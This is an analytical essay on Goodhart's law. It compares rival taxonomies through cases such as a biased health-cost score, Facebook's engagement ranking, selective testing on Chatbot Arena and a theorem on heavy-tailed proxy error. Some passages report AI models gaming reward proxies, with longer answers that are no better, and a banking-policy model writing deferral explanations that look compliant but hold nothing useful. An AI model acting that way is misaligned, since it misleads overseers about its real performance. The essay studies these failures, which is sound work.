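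Some writers apply Goodhart's law more broadly, to any harm from a poor proxy, even one that was wrong from the start. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) includes a similar example in a discussion of the law. A model meant to predict strokes picked out people who had had accidental injuries, benign breast lumps or colonoscopies, because it had mostly learned who uses a lot of health care.

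The failure could also technically be extremal. Manheim and Garrabrant count a case as extremal when the ignored cause is distributed differently from the expected error, because the regulator then has an insufficient model. But an extremal failure needs an ordinary range in which the proxy works, and here the gap in health also appears at ordinary scores.

If G is future cost, nothing failed, because the score was accurate for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues concede that cost is a reasonable target, since the programmes exist partly to save money. They answer that the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, so even someone who cares only about money might do better to predict avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays. They trained three models on the same data to compare the options. For the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, they found:

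| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The regressional correction would have left the ranking unchanged and enrolled nobody new, but changing the target did help. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With a new target that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. These counts may understate the problem, since doctors can only record conditions in patients who come to see them.

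### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would encourage people to interact with friends and family instead of passively watching and reading. He said research had found that passive use was worse for well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) cited internal documents and reported a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

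Facebook scored "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, with points. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected. Later that year Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that its most divisive posts were doing best. His example, a list of things that white people are "guilty of saying", drew 16,000 comments, many from people who criticized BuzzFeed or argued about race. If every comment counted as significant, together they were worth the same as 480,000 likes before multipliers. The reported weights don't distinguish friendly comments from insults.

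On a causal reading, Facebook's own ranking change caused the failure. Comments may have been a fair sign of close relationships under the old ranking, but the new one could also raise the number of comments by showing people posts that start arguments, much as the Bing bug raised queries by frustrating users. Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshared material amplified angry voices, and they found misinformation and violent content unusually common among reshares. A ranking that favours such posts would do harm even if publishers didn't change what they posted.

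But publishers did change what they wrote, which supports the adversarial label. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had shifted from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. This is a cobra effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, since Facebook rewarded publishers with a larger audience for raising its measure. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, similarly said that any optimization will be exploited in some ways.

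The evidence for this adaptation comes mostly from people with something to gain. A party that campaigns negatively has a reason to blame the platform, and so did BuzzFeed, which had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but that rise was measured over 15 months that began before the ranking change, just after clashes over Catalan independence.

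The extremal label also has some support. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy and meaningful to users, so a milder version of the change might have kept this benefit without the quarrels. Facebook would have had to try the same formula at several strengths to show that, but Hagey and Horwitz report no such test.

Facebook could separate the causal reading from the adversarial one by applying the old and new rankings to posts from before January 2018, when nobody was yet writing for the new formula. If the new ranking fills feeds with quarrels from those posts, the fault is causal. If it does so only with posts from 2019, the fault is adversarial and publishers are responsible.

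The closest evidence comes from Facebook's tests of "downstream MSI", the part of the formula that promoted a post if the algorithm predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. In early tests, weakening this part for civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content. If Facebook ran these tests in the usual way, on random groups of users over the same period, both groups drew on the same supply of posts, so only the ranking can explain the difference. That favours the causal reading. But publishers had already had time to adapt, so we can't tell from these tests how much harm the ranking would have done with the posts of 2017.

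Facebook's case is most plausibly a causal failure that publishers then made worse. Outrage worked for publishers because the ranking already rewarded it. Labeling every case in which another agent responds as adversarial, as a quick diagnosis would, hides the causal failure and wrongly suggests secrecy as the remedy. Facebook's algorithm was already proprietary, and Peretti could still see from BuzzFeed's own numbers what it rewarded.

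Facebook weakened downstream MSI for civic and health content in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other content. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 the company said it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content.

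Zuckerberg's condition is easier to understand if the goal was to keep people active on Facebook. The 2018 change worked by that standard, since tests that August found it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. The results look much worse if the goal was well-being, because in Facebook's repeated surveys that summer, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had declined.

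### Private tests on a chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. A statistical model turns these votes into scores. On the Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and published only the best score. It counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025. These counts are approximate, because the researchers identified each model's developer by asking the model. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

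Publishing the best of many noisy scores is a regressional failure, as it was when Airbnb added up its winning tests. Singh and colleagues demonstrated the noise by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is only statistical noise. That is true, but the complaint is that a developer can benefit from this noise by publishing the higher score.

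The two sides disagree more seriously about how much a developer can gain this way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two inconsistent results for its simulation, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replies that such numbers depend on how much variation the researchers assumed. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

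The duplicated model, whose scores had margins of about 21 points either way, allows a rough check. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical versions would look about two standard errors, or 22 points, better than it is. More votes for each version would reduce this inflation. A model with a 22-point lead wins only 53% of the time, but that lead matters on a leaderboard where four models are within 17 points of each other.

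Fresh votes dilute the error. If LMArena pools them with the earlier ones, then roughly:

remaining error = initial error × votes before release / all votes

Based on LMArena's figures, 2,000 fresh votes would reduce the error from 11 points to 6.6, and 27,000 would reduce it to 1.1. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions of a model in parallel, LMArena at first planned to mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. More than half the error would remain at that point unless LMArena discarded the earlier votes. In a policy updated in September, LMArena (2025) applied the idea to every model tested before release and required "enough" fresh votes, without giving a number.

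The case is also adversarial, since developers want a high rank and LMArena wants an accurate ranking. Manheim and Garrabrant call this combination the non-causal cobra effect, in which an incentive leads agents to make a regressional or extremal error worse by selection. The label again depends on whose goal counts as G. If Meta used the votes to find its own best version, its mistake would be regressional. For someone using the leaderboard to choose a model, Meta is the other agent, so the failure is adversarial.

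Meta tuned its entry as well as selecting it. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the publicly available version to the site. Fresh votes can't correct for this kind of tuning, because new visitors will probably like the customized answers as much as earlier visitors did.

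Whether such tuning is a failure depends on what the leaderboard is for. The Decoder reports that LMArena thinks it is good if testing helps developers optimize for millions of people's preferences. On that view, noise is the only error. *Why machines will still not rule the world* instead compares the votes with performance in long tasks that have real consequences, and argues that the votes measure how persuasive typical users find an answer. On this second view, collecting more votes would not close the gap between persuasiveness and performance.

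Singh and colleagues tested whether gains on the Arena carry over to other tasks by training a small model three times, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training mix. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, the model's win rate against one of Meta's older models rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The gains did not carry over, but the small loss on MMLU didn't grow with the amount of Arena data, so the results don't support an extremal label.

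LMArena points out that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment can't establish how much the training would improve a score on the Arena. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with human rankings on the site. But that correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena prompts, which would be the kind of failure Goodhart's law describes.

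Collecting fresh votes and testing on other tasks would settle which label fits any one model. If its advantage disappears with fresh votes, the developer selected noise. If the advantage survives but the model does no better on other tasks, the developer tuned it to the voters. Publishing the scores of all 27 Meta versions would also help. If they vary more than the scores of identical models would by chance, Meta was choosing between versions that really differed.

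Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a developer can test, for example to three at a time. LMArena still allows several private versions, but it has adopted the remedy for regressional failure, which is to measure again. Measuring again works against noise whatever the developer's motives. Garrabrant's remedy for adversarial failures is secrecy, which is hardly possible here because any developer can find out what people like by asking them.

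Singh and colleagues also found that LMArena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models to visitors, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. The mix of prompts changes over time, so a retired model's score reflects conditions that no longer apply. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the other three. Retiring models would distort the ranking even if no developer cared about its rank, so this fault isn't a Goodhart failure.

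### Zillow's offers for houses

In 2021, after heavy losses, the US property website Zillow announced that it would close its business of buying and reselling houses. To make a profit, it had to buy houses for less than they would later sell for, and it relied on estimates of their value. At least three mechanisms could make such a business overpay.

Suppose a company offers each owner its estimate of the house's value, and the estimates have normally distributed errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of $20,000. If every owner accepts, the errors cancel out. If owners know what their houses are worth and sell only when the offer is higher, the company overpays by about $16,000 on average, because the average positive error is 0.8 standard deviations. The calculation is regressional, but the sellers select which houses are sold using knowledge the company lacks, which supports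 the adversarial label. A company that competes with other buyers can also lose money when owners have no special knowledge, because it tends to buy the houses it has overvalued, and that failure would be purely regressional. The extremal explanation is that a model fitted while prices were rising quickly will overvalue houses in general once the rise slows.

Later sale prices of the houses whose owners refused an offer would help separate these explanations. If the company had overvalued those houses as much as the ones it bought, the market had changed. If it had overvalued only the ones it bought, the cause was selection. To find out whether owners' knowledge mattered, the company could compare older houses, which may have hidden defects, with new standardized ones, whose owners know little that a buyer doesn't.

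### The competing labels compared

| Case | Candidate labels | Deciding fact | Remedy tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-cost score | Regressional, extremal, or no Goodhart failure | Whether equally ill Black patients cost less before anyone ranked patients by cost. They almost certainly did, so the target was wrong from the start | A target that combines health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients with the same score by 84% |
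| Facebook's 2018 ranking | Causal, adversarial, extremal | Whether the new ranking spreads quarrels when applied to posts from before the change. Later tests favour a causal failure that publishers made worse | Less weight on expected comments and reshares, first for civic and health content |
| Chatbot Arena | Regressional, adversarial, causal | Whether a model's advantage survives fresh votes and, if so, whether it extends to other tasks | A "preliminary" mark on scores until enough fresh votes arrive |
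| Zillow's house purchases | Regressional, extremal, adversarial | Whether the estimates were also too high for houses whose owners refused to sell | Closing the business |

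## Objections to the four categories and rival classifications

Facebook's ranking change and the private tests on Chatbot Arena each fit more than one of the four labels. These failures may have had several causes, or the categories may overlap, so that careful people can classify the same failure differently. Critics have questioned the regressional, causal and adversarial categories, and several researchers have proposed other classifications.

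### Regressional Goodhart as ordinary measurement error

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post responding to Garrabrant, argues that regressional Goodhart isn't an instance of Goodhart's law. Suppose a basketball team picks players by height, taller players are better on average across the whole range of heights, and none of the other variants applies. Height was an imperfect measure of ability before the team used it, and it's no worse a measure among the tallest candidates. The team will probably miss the best player, but only because it can't measure ability perfectly. The post would reserve the law for failures that go beyond this unavoidable error. By that standard, the overstated gains at Airbnb wouldn't count, since they come entirely from noise in the tests.

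The reply is that a proxy does get worse in one respect when people select on it. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) writes that a metric that correlates with the goal today will inevitably correlate less closely once people use it, for example by looking only at its high values. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect "tails come apart".

In the normal model M = G + X, where G and X each have variance 1, the correlation between M and G falls from 0.71 across all cases to 0.52 in the top half by M, 0.38 in the top tenth and 0.30 in the top hundredth. If we draw two cases at random from the whole population, the one with the higher M also has the higher G 75% of the time, compared with about 59% if we draw both from the top hundredth.

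The critic anticipates this reply, noting that narrowing the range of the data usually lowers a correlation, but doubts that Garrabrant had this in mind. In the model, an extra point of M still predicts an extra half point of G, even in the top hundredth. The correlation falls only because the selected cases have similar values of M while the noise within them is as large as before. This doesn't hurt a team that wants one player, but a team that wants to rank its finalists needs a measure other than height.

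So the dispute is partly about which relationship has to collapse, since regressional failures qualify if it's the correlation between M and G but not if it's the rule that predicts G from M. The critic concedes that it's arguably unintuitive that M and G diverge at the extremes, and would accept a regressional category for cases where a high correlation leaves more error at the top than people expect. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi describe formal work that classifies proxies instead by whether optimizing them helps or harms the goal, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that noise alone can produce either result.

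Whether or not regressional failures fall under Goodhart's law, the category is also useful in practice, because someone diagnosing a failing measure needs a name for failures they can correct with past data. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between regressional and extremal failures to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Airbnb could estimate a correction from its past tests because its next tests would resemble them, but nobody can estimate a correction for states that nobody has observed.

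### A category that agents define

Garrabrant defines regressional and extremal failures by the statistics of M and G, but adversarial failures by who acts. The forum critic points out that it's hard to show that categories defined in such different terms don't overlap or that they cover every case. The critic has since accepted this, because no single formalism seems to capture Goodhart's law, but still finds the adversarial category too broad.

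The critic suggests dividing it by what is wrong with the incentive. Sometimes the wrong behavior earns the highest reward. In other cases the right behavior does, but the incentives for moving toward it are faulty. For example, suppose a tax takes 10% of a person's whole income if they earn up to $50,000, and 15% of the whole income if they earn more. Someone who earns $50,000 keeps $45,000, but after a $1,000 raise they keep only $43,350. Agents can also corrupt the information used to set their rewards, as when executives at the US mortgage company Fannie Mae inflated its reported earnings because their bonuses depended on them.

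Manheim replied in a comment on the post that all multi-agent failures are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) accordingly lists only regressional, extremal and causal failures as basic mechanisms, and describes how other agents trigger them. Agents may accidentally steer a system into failure, or waste resources competing when their goals are compatible. They may also exploit gaps in a victim's model, supply false evidence, hide true evidence, or take over the computer the victim runs on.

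The accidental kind shows why this helps. In one of Manheim's models, each agent adds to a shared total, and everyone gains until the total passes a threshold that nobody can see. Suppose three fishing fleets each take 3 from a stock that can sustain a total catch of 10. Any one fleet could safely raise its catch to 4, but if all three do, the total is 12 and the stock collapses. The mechanism is extremal, and no fleet had to be hostile. In Manheim's real example, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. The fleets need a shared limit, which Garrabrant's advice to keep the measure secret would not suggest.

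Manheim concedes much of the objection in his reply. If other agents always work through one of the other variants, then adversarial Goodhart isn't a fourth mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant had already said that agents create their effects through any of the earlier patterns. It would be clearer to give each failure two labels, one for the mechanism and one for whoever set it off. On this scheme, the failure of the Nairobi scoring rule was causal and set off by the participants, and the failure of the Chatbot Arena scores was regressional and set off by the developers.

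The remedy then depends more on the mechanism than on who set off the failure. Collecting new votes removes noise that happened to favour a developer, but another week of phone data from Nairobi would contain the same faked texts. Knowing who set off the failure helps predict whether it will return, since developers who can no longer benefit from noise will look for something else to exploit.

Manheim's finer types can also help identify a remedy. When a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes only one score, it is hiding true evidence. Described that way, the failure has a clear remedy, which Singh and colleagues recommend: publish every score.

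### When people respond to a classifier

Causal and adversarial failures are hardest to separate when people adapt to a classifier, a rule that an organization uses to sort them. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a software company that scores job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants learn this and contribute more, and they do so for the same reason whether or not contributing builds skill. If it does, the company gets better engineers, but if skilled engineers merely tend to contribute, the score rises and skill doesn't.

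Miller and colleagues therefore define the effect of a rule without mentioning anyone's motives. In terms of the goal G:

improvement = average G after people respond − average G before

If this is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. This leads to the objection that the causal question alone settles the classification, so calling the applicants adversaries adds only a moral judgement. Miller and colleagues say that "gaming" usually means bad from the point of view of whoever runs the system. They cite an argument by Burrell and others that people may legitimately try to control a rule that affects them.

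A company might hope to prevent gaming by scoring only the things that cause skill, but this isn't necessary. Suppose practice raises ability, ability raises a test score, and the rule rewards only the score. People can change how much they practise, and they can also push up the score directly. Miller and colleagues give these changes a cost:

cost = ½ (A × practice² + 2B × practice × score + D × score²)

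Here "practice" and "score" stand for the size of each change, and AD − B² = 1. The best response is to change practice by −B and the score by A. With A = 1.25, B = −0.5 and D = 1, practice and ability both rise by 0.5, although the rule uses neither. A negative B means that raising practice and the score together takes less effort than raising each separately, as it might if practice made the test tricks easier to learn. If B is +0.5 instead, practice and ability both fall by 0.5, even though the rule and the causal structure are the same and only the effort required has changed.

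Miller and colleagues also prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is as hard as discovering which variables cause which others. This explains why Garrabrant's advice to check that the proxy causes the goal is so hard to follow. It also means a lender or employer can't avoid causal questions by labelling the problem adversarial.

The argument for keeping both labels is that they address different practical questions. Hiding the formula in Nairobi reduced the error without changing the relation between texts and income, whereas hiding Bing's measure would have changed nothing. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) treats the two as separate parts of one problem. People change their features in response to the rule, those changes may then affect the outcomes, and a learning method has to allow for both.

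Confusing the two can also do harm. A company that treated every extra open-source contribution as an attack would ignore contributions and so discourage a useful way to train. Miller and colleagues warn that methods which try to prevent all adaptation can be too conservative for this reason.

### How steadily people apply the labels

Published examples suggest that people who apply the four categories separately don't mostly agree, as they would if the categories were clear. One forum writer considered people's agreement as a sign that he was right, and tried to classify the case where they agree because he has power over them. He labelled it adversarial, then causal, then regressional and finally adversarial again, and asked whether anyone would argue for extremal. He also felt that many of his causal examples could be reclassified as regressional, though he couldn't explain why. A commenter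 illustrated regressional failure with an empty email inbox, which is a decent sign of finished work until someone sets up a filter that deletes all incoming mail. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, setting up the filter is metric manipulation, which is a causal failure.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses long answers to illustrate both causal failure, as in the comparison with GPT-4o, and extremal failure. In the causal version, length by itself never helps. In the extremal version, longer answers are better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond some length. The paper doesn't contradict itself, since these are two explanations of one observation, but a reader who sees only that a model's answers have become long and no better can't tell which is right. One test would be to lengthen answers a little without adding information and ask people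 whether they improved.

The same paper describes regressional Goodhart as the special case of causal Goodhart that involves noise, and predicts that the two will look alike in its experiments. Manheim and Garrabrant separate the two categories because a regressional failure needs no intervention. The paper also says adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy (the model in training) manipulates the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition also covers people, such as the borrowers and publishers in the earlier cases.

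*Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) gave a language model invented banking cases and a written policy to follow. The model could defer a case to a human, with an explanation. In 27% of its deferrals, the explanation looked compliant but contained nothing that would help the human decide. The paper calls this a regressional failure, in which proxy and target share common causes that break down outside the training distribution. On Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, however, shared causes suggest a causal failure, and a breakdown outside the training distribution suggests an extremal one. The paper also describes a conflict between principal and agent, which suggests an adversarial failure.

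Their remedy doesn't fit the regressional label either. They put fixed rules outside the model to decide about a third of the cases, rather than correcting a forecast or measuring again. The share of empty deferrals fell to 7%, but the rules' explanations score perfectly by design, and about 41% of the deferrals the model still wrote itself were empty. The improvement came from taking clear-cut decisions away from the model. The model deferred so few cases under the written policy that the difference in empty deferrals wasn't statistically significant under ordinary conditions.

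These examples show that people disagree, but not how often. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* proposes sorting existing lists of examples into the four categories as a test. A proper version would give the same descriptions to several people, have them choose labels independently, and compare their agreement with the level expected by chance. Neither the forum post nor Manheim and Garrabrant's paper reports such a test. Without one, it's unclear whether the categories are vague or these writers were careless with them.

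### Errors of structure, function and randomness

Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, presents a rival scheme from Convergence Analysis, a research group. It treats every Goodhart failure as a mistaken belief about a causal diagram, which is a drawing of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Someone can make three kinds of mistake:

- A structural error is a missing or false arrow. For example, drug developers may have targeted plaques that are only a symptom of Alzheimer's disease.
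- A functional error gets the arrow right but the shape of the effect wrong. Doctors who advised parents to keep small children away from allergens got the opposite of what they wanted.
- A randomness error gets the chance variation wrong, as when a planner underestimates how common severe accidents are.

The scheme also classifies mistakes by why they occurred. The belief may have been wrong from the start, the world may have changed since, or the person's own action may have changed it. Combining the three kinds of mistake with the three reasons gives nine categories.

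The Bing bug fits this scheme easily because it exposed a structural error that was there from the start. The diagram behind Bing's goals had an arrow from satisfaction to queries but none from poor results to queries. The scheme also helps identify the repair, since adding the missing arrow shows that the number of queries can't serve as the measure. Kohavi and colleagues found their new measure in much this way.

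Other cases are harder to classify. Mateusz treats adversarial Goodhart as a change in the world since the person learned the diagram. But people in Nairobi changed their behaviour because of the scoring rule, so the designer's own action seems to have caused the change. Mateusz's randomness errors also include "noise" that an opponent has chosen, so even the kind of mistake is uncertain.

The Airbnb case is no clearer. Mateusz says that regressional Goodhart occurs when an intervention affects the measure directly, without going through the target, which Manheim and Garrabrant would call causal. Airbnb's errors came from the random assignment of users, not from anything the company did to its measure. They are closer to his example of someone who overlooks regression to the mean, which he classes as a randomness error. The nine categories require more detail than the original four, but they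 don't remove the disagreements.

### Gaps between what designers want and what they get

In 2019, Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar proposed a classification that sorts failures by the stage at which an AI system's objective departs from what its designer wanted. The designer starts with wishes, chooses a type of formula that can express them, writes one formula of that type, and turns it into a program. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* cites this classification among theoretical models of Goodhart's law.

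A failure is regressional if even the best formula of the chosen type differs from what the designer wants. It is extremal if a better formula of that type existed than the one the designer wrote down. A causal failure arises later, when the system tampers with the machinery that produces its reward. For example, an agent that should deliver diamonds changes its reward function so that rocks count too.

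In the GPT-4o update, the type of formula was at fault if no choice of weights on OpenAI's reward signals could have served users well. The earlier mix had worked better, so the fault was probably in the new weights and signals. The mapping therefore also gives the extremal label, without requiring us to know how far the new model had moved from familiar states. For such failures, Krakovna and Kumar recommend taking the proxy less literally, for example by using a quantilizer or a penalty for side effects. OpenAI's return to the earlier version had a similar effect.

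Krakovna and Kumar doubt the boundary they draw between regressional and extremal failures, because a badly chosen type of formula could also cause an extremal failure. They also can't assign adversarial failures to one stage, since an adversary can exploit a gap at any stage.

### The cost of manipulating the data

Almost half a century after stating his law, Charles Goodhart co-wrote *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). The paper models a statistician who fits a scoring formula to honest data and publishes it. People then alter their data to raise their scores, as long as the gain exceeds the cost. The model covers only this kind of failure, but the paper derives a correction to the formula from the functional form of that cost.

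In a formula with one behaviour, each unit adds b to the score, and c measures how hard the behaviour is to fake. If the cost of faking depends on the absolute amount faked and rises with its square, people fake b / c units, as in the Nairobi model, and the score rises by b² / c. With b = 0.75 and c = 1, everyone fakes 0.75 units and gains about 0.56 points. The statistician can keep the formula and subtract 0.56 from every score.

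For financial statements, Hennessy and Goodhart think the cost may more realistically depend on the percentage by which someone changes the true figure. People with larger true values then fake more, so subtracting a constant no longer works. The statistician has to reduce b to a published value p that satisfies p + p²/c = b. With the same numbers, p is 0.5. Someone whose true value is 10 fakes another 5 and gets a score of 15 × 0.5 = 7.5, which is what the honest formula would have given.

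The same procedure produces both corrections. The statistician calculates how people would alter the original data in response to each candidate set of weights, then chooses the set that predicts best after the alterations. Björkegren and colleagues took a similar approach in Nairobi.

The Nairobi results also show the limits of the simple corrections. Hennessy and Goodhart assume that everyone faces the same cost function, but people in Nairobi differed in how easily they could game the rule. No single deduction could be right for all of them, so the manipulation-robust rule had to change the weights.

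The model also helps explain when regularization works against gaming. If all behaviours are equally hard to fake, gaming inflates scores in proportion to the sum of the squared weights, so shrinking the weights reduces the inflation. LASSO backfired in the example from Björkegren and colleagues because one behaviour was much easier to fake than the other. The adversarial label covers both situations, which differ only in how hard each behaviour is to fake.

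Even a perfect correction leaves some waste. Once the statistician deducts 0.56 points from everyone, a person who doesn't fake gets a score that is too low, so everyone keeps paying to fake and nobody gains. Hennessy and Goodhart find that a statistician who ignores these costs shrinks the weights less than would be best for society. Averaging several models reduces the waste.

### Poor data, unclear goals and competition

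Manheim later sorted failures by what someone designing a metric might get wrong. *Building less-flawed metrics*, the later version of his paper, gives four causes:

- Suitable data are hard to find, so people measure what is easy.
- The metric correlates imperfectly with the goal.
- People misuse a correlation in a way that creates perverse incentives.
- The goal is unclear or incoherent.

None of the four Goodhart variants described the health-cost score well, but it fits the problem of unsuitable data. Insurance claims record costs for every patient, while the need for care is harder to measure. Manheim's list covers such a case because it includes metrics that were poor from the start, and it points towards the remedy that worked.

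Garrabrant's taxonomy leaves out failures caused by an unclear goal, because it always takes the goal, G, as given. In his 2020 paper, Manheim imagines a committee whose members want different things, so no metric can satisfy them all. He recommends structured discussion and compromise before anyone chooses a metric. The dispute over what Chatbot Arena should measure is this kind of problem, and collecting more votes can't settle it.

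*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* offers an explanation of why such failures are so common. People have to build a proxy with limited time and resources, so it leaves things out. For example, journal editors want to know whether a result will replicate, but they must decide whether to publish it before anyone can find out. Any proxy that decides a competition also becomes a target for the competitors. The theory therefore predicts trouble for Chatbot Arena however carefully LMArena counts the votes, because developers compete for rank. It is more useful for predicting where proxies will fail than for choosing a repair, because it applies in the same way to a leaderboard, an exam and a scientific journal.

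### Which classification predicts the remedy

A classification is more useful than its rivals if it leads people to the right repair. The cases allow a rough comparison:

| Case | What helped | Advice from the original four | Advice from a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-cost score | A target closer to health needs | None that fits | Manheim: look for data closer to the goal |
| GPT-4o update | Return to the earlier version | Stay near familiar states | Krakovna and Kumar: take the proxy less literally |
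| Bing bug | A measure that poor results can't easily raise | Check that the proxy causes the goal | Mateusz: find the missing arrow |
| Nairobi scoring rule | Secrecy, and less weight on behaviour that is easy to fake | Secrecy | Hennessy and Goodhart: calculate how people will respond, then refit |
| Chatbot Arena | Fresh votes, for the noise | Measure again if regressional, secrecy if adversarial | Manheim: reveal the hidden scores |

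No rival does better in every case. Hennessy and Goodhart's model is the most precise guide when people respond to a published formula, and it still applies when the formula can't be kept secret. But it requires estimates of how difficult or expensive faking is, and it can't help with the Bing bug, where nobody was faking. Manheim's list works better when the measure was wrong from the start or people disagree about the goal. For GPT-4o, Krakovna and Kumar's mapping leads to much the same advice as the extremal label. Mateusz's scheme is more specific about the Bing bug than Garrabrant's advice, but someone has to discover the missing arrow before they can use the scheme to name it.

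The original four categories are still a reasonable place to start, as long as people ask about the mechanism and the agents separately. Separating those questions would have prevented the worst advice in the table, which is to address the Chatbot Arena problem with secrecy because developers were involved.

The comparison favours every scheme to some extent, because it's easy to find a category that matches a remedy when we already know what worked. In a fairer test, people would read a description of a failure, classify it and choose a remedy before learning what happened. The test could also measure how much they agree.

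## The view that the distribution of errors decides the outcome

Garrabrant's view that regressional Goodhart is the most benign variant holds in the basic model, where the noise is normally distributed and the goal G keeps rising with the proxy M. But several researchers argue that the view depends on that distribution. If a proxy makes very large errors often enough, noise alone can make selection useless, without any change of regime, mistaken intervention or hostile agent.

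### How a very high score comes about

Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, ask what a very high proxy value is likely to consist of. Suppose the proxy M is 10, so the goal and the error X must add up to 10. The most likely combination is the one with the lowest improbability, measured as minus the natural logarithm of the probability density, dropping constants. Each extra unit of improbability makes a combination about 2.7 times less likely.

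Suppose the goal G and the error X are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. A value z then has a log density z²/2 below the peak. When the proxy M = G + X is 10, an even split of G = 5 and X = 5 lowers the joint log density by 12.5 + 12.5 = 25. If the error supplies all 10, the drop is 50. Because the drop grows with the square of each value, the even split is the most likely combination. At M = 20 the most likely combination is 10 and 10, so the goal keeps rising with the proxy.

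Now suppose the goal is still normal but the density of the error falls only as the fourth power of its size, so that an error of x lowers the log density by 4 ln x. If a score of 10 comes entirely from error, the log density falls by 4 ln 10, or about 9. If it comes equally from the goal and the error, the log density falls by 12.5 + 4 ln 5, or about 19, which makes the even split some 17,000 times less likely. Doubling an error from 10 to 20 lowers the log density by less than 3 more. A very high score is therefore most likely to combine a huge error with an ordinary goal value.

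Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as the value grows. The table below gives the average goal at a given proxy value when the goal has mean 0 and variance 1. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose density far from zero falls as the inverse fourth power of the distance. The normal errors have the same variance, 3.

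| Proxy value | Average goal, heavy-tailed errors | Average goal, normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 2.50 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 5.00 |

At low scores the heavy-tailed proxy is more accurate, because most of its errors are smaller. A team that tested both proxies with mild selection would choose the heavy-tailed one, which later fails.

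### The theorem and its converse

Kwa and Thomas proved a general version in a technical appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), and published it with a co-author as part of *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). The regulator keeps only the options with M above a threshold t, and then raises t. The theorem has four conditions:

- The goal and the error are independent.
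- The goal has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When two independent errors have a huge sum, one of them almost always supplies nearly all of it.
- The goal has a sufficiently lighter tail. For some power p greater than 1, tᵖ × P(G > t) / P(X > t) must go to zero as t grows.

Under these conditions, the average goal among the selected options returns to the average among all options:

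E[G | M ≥ t] → E[G]

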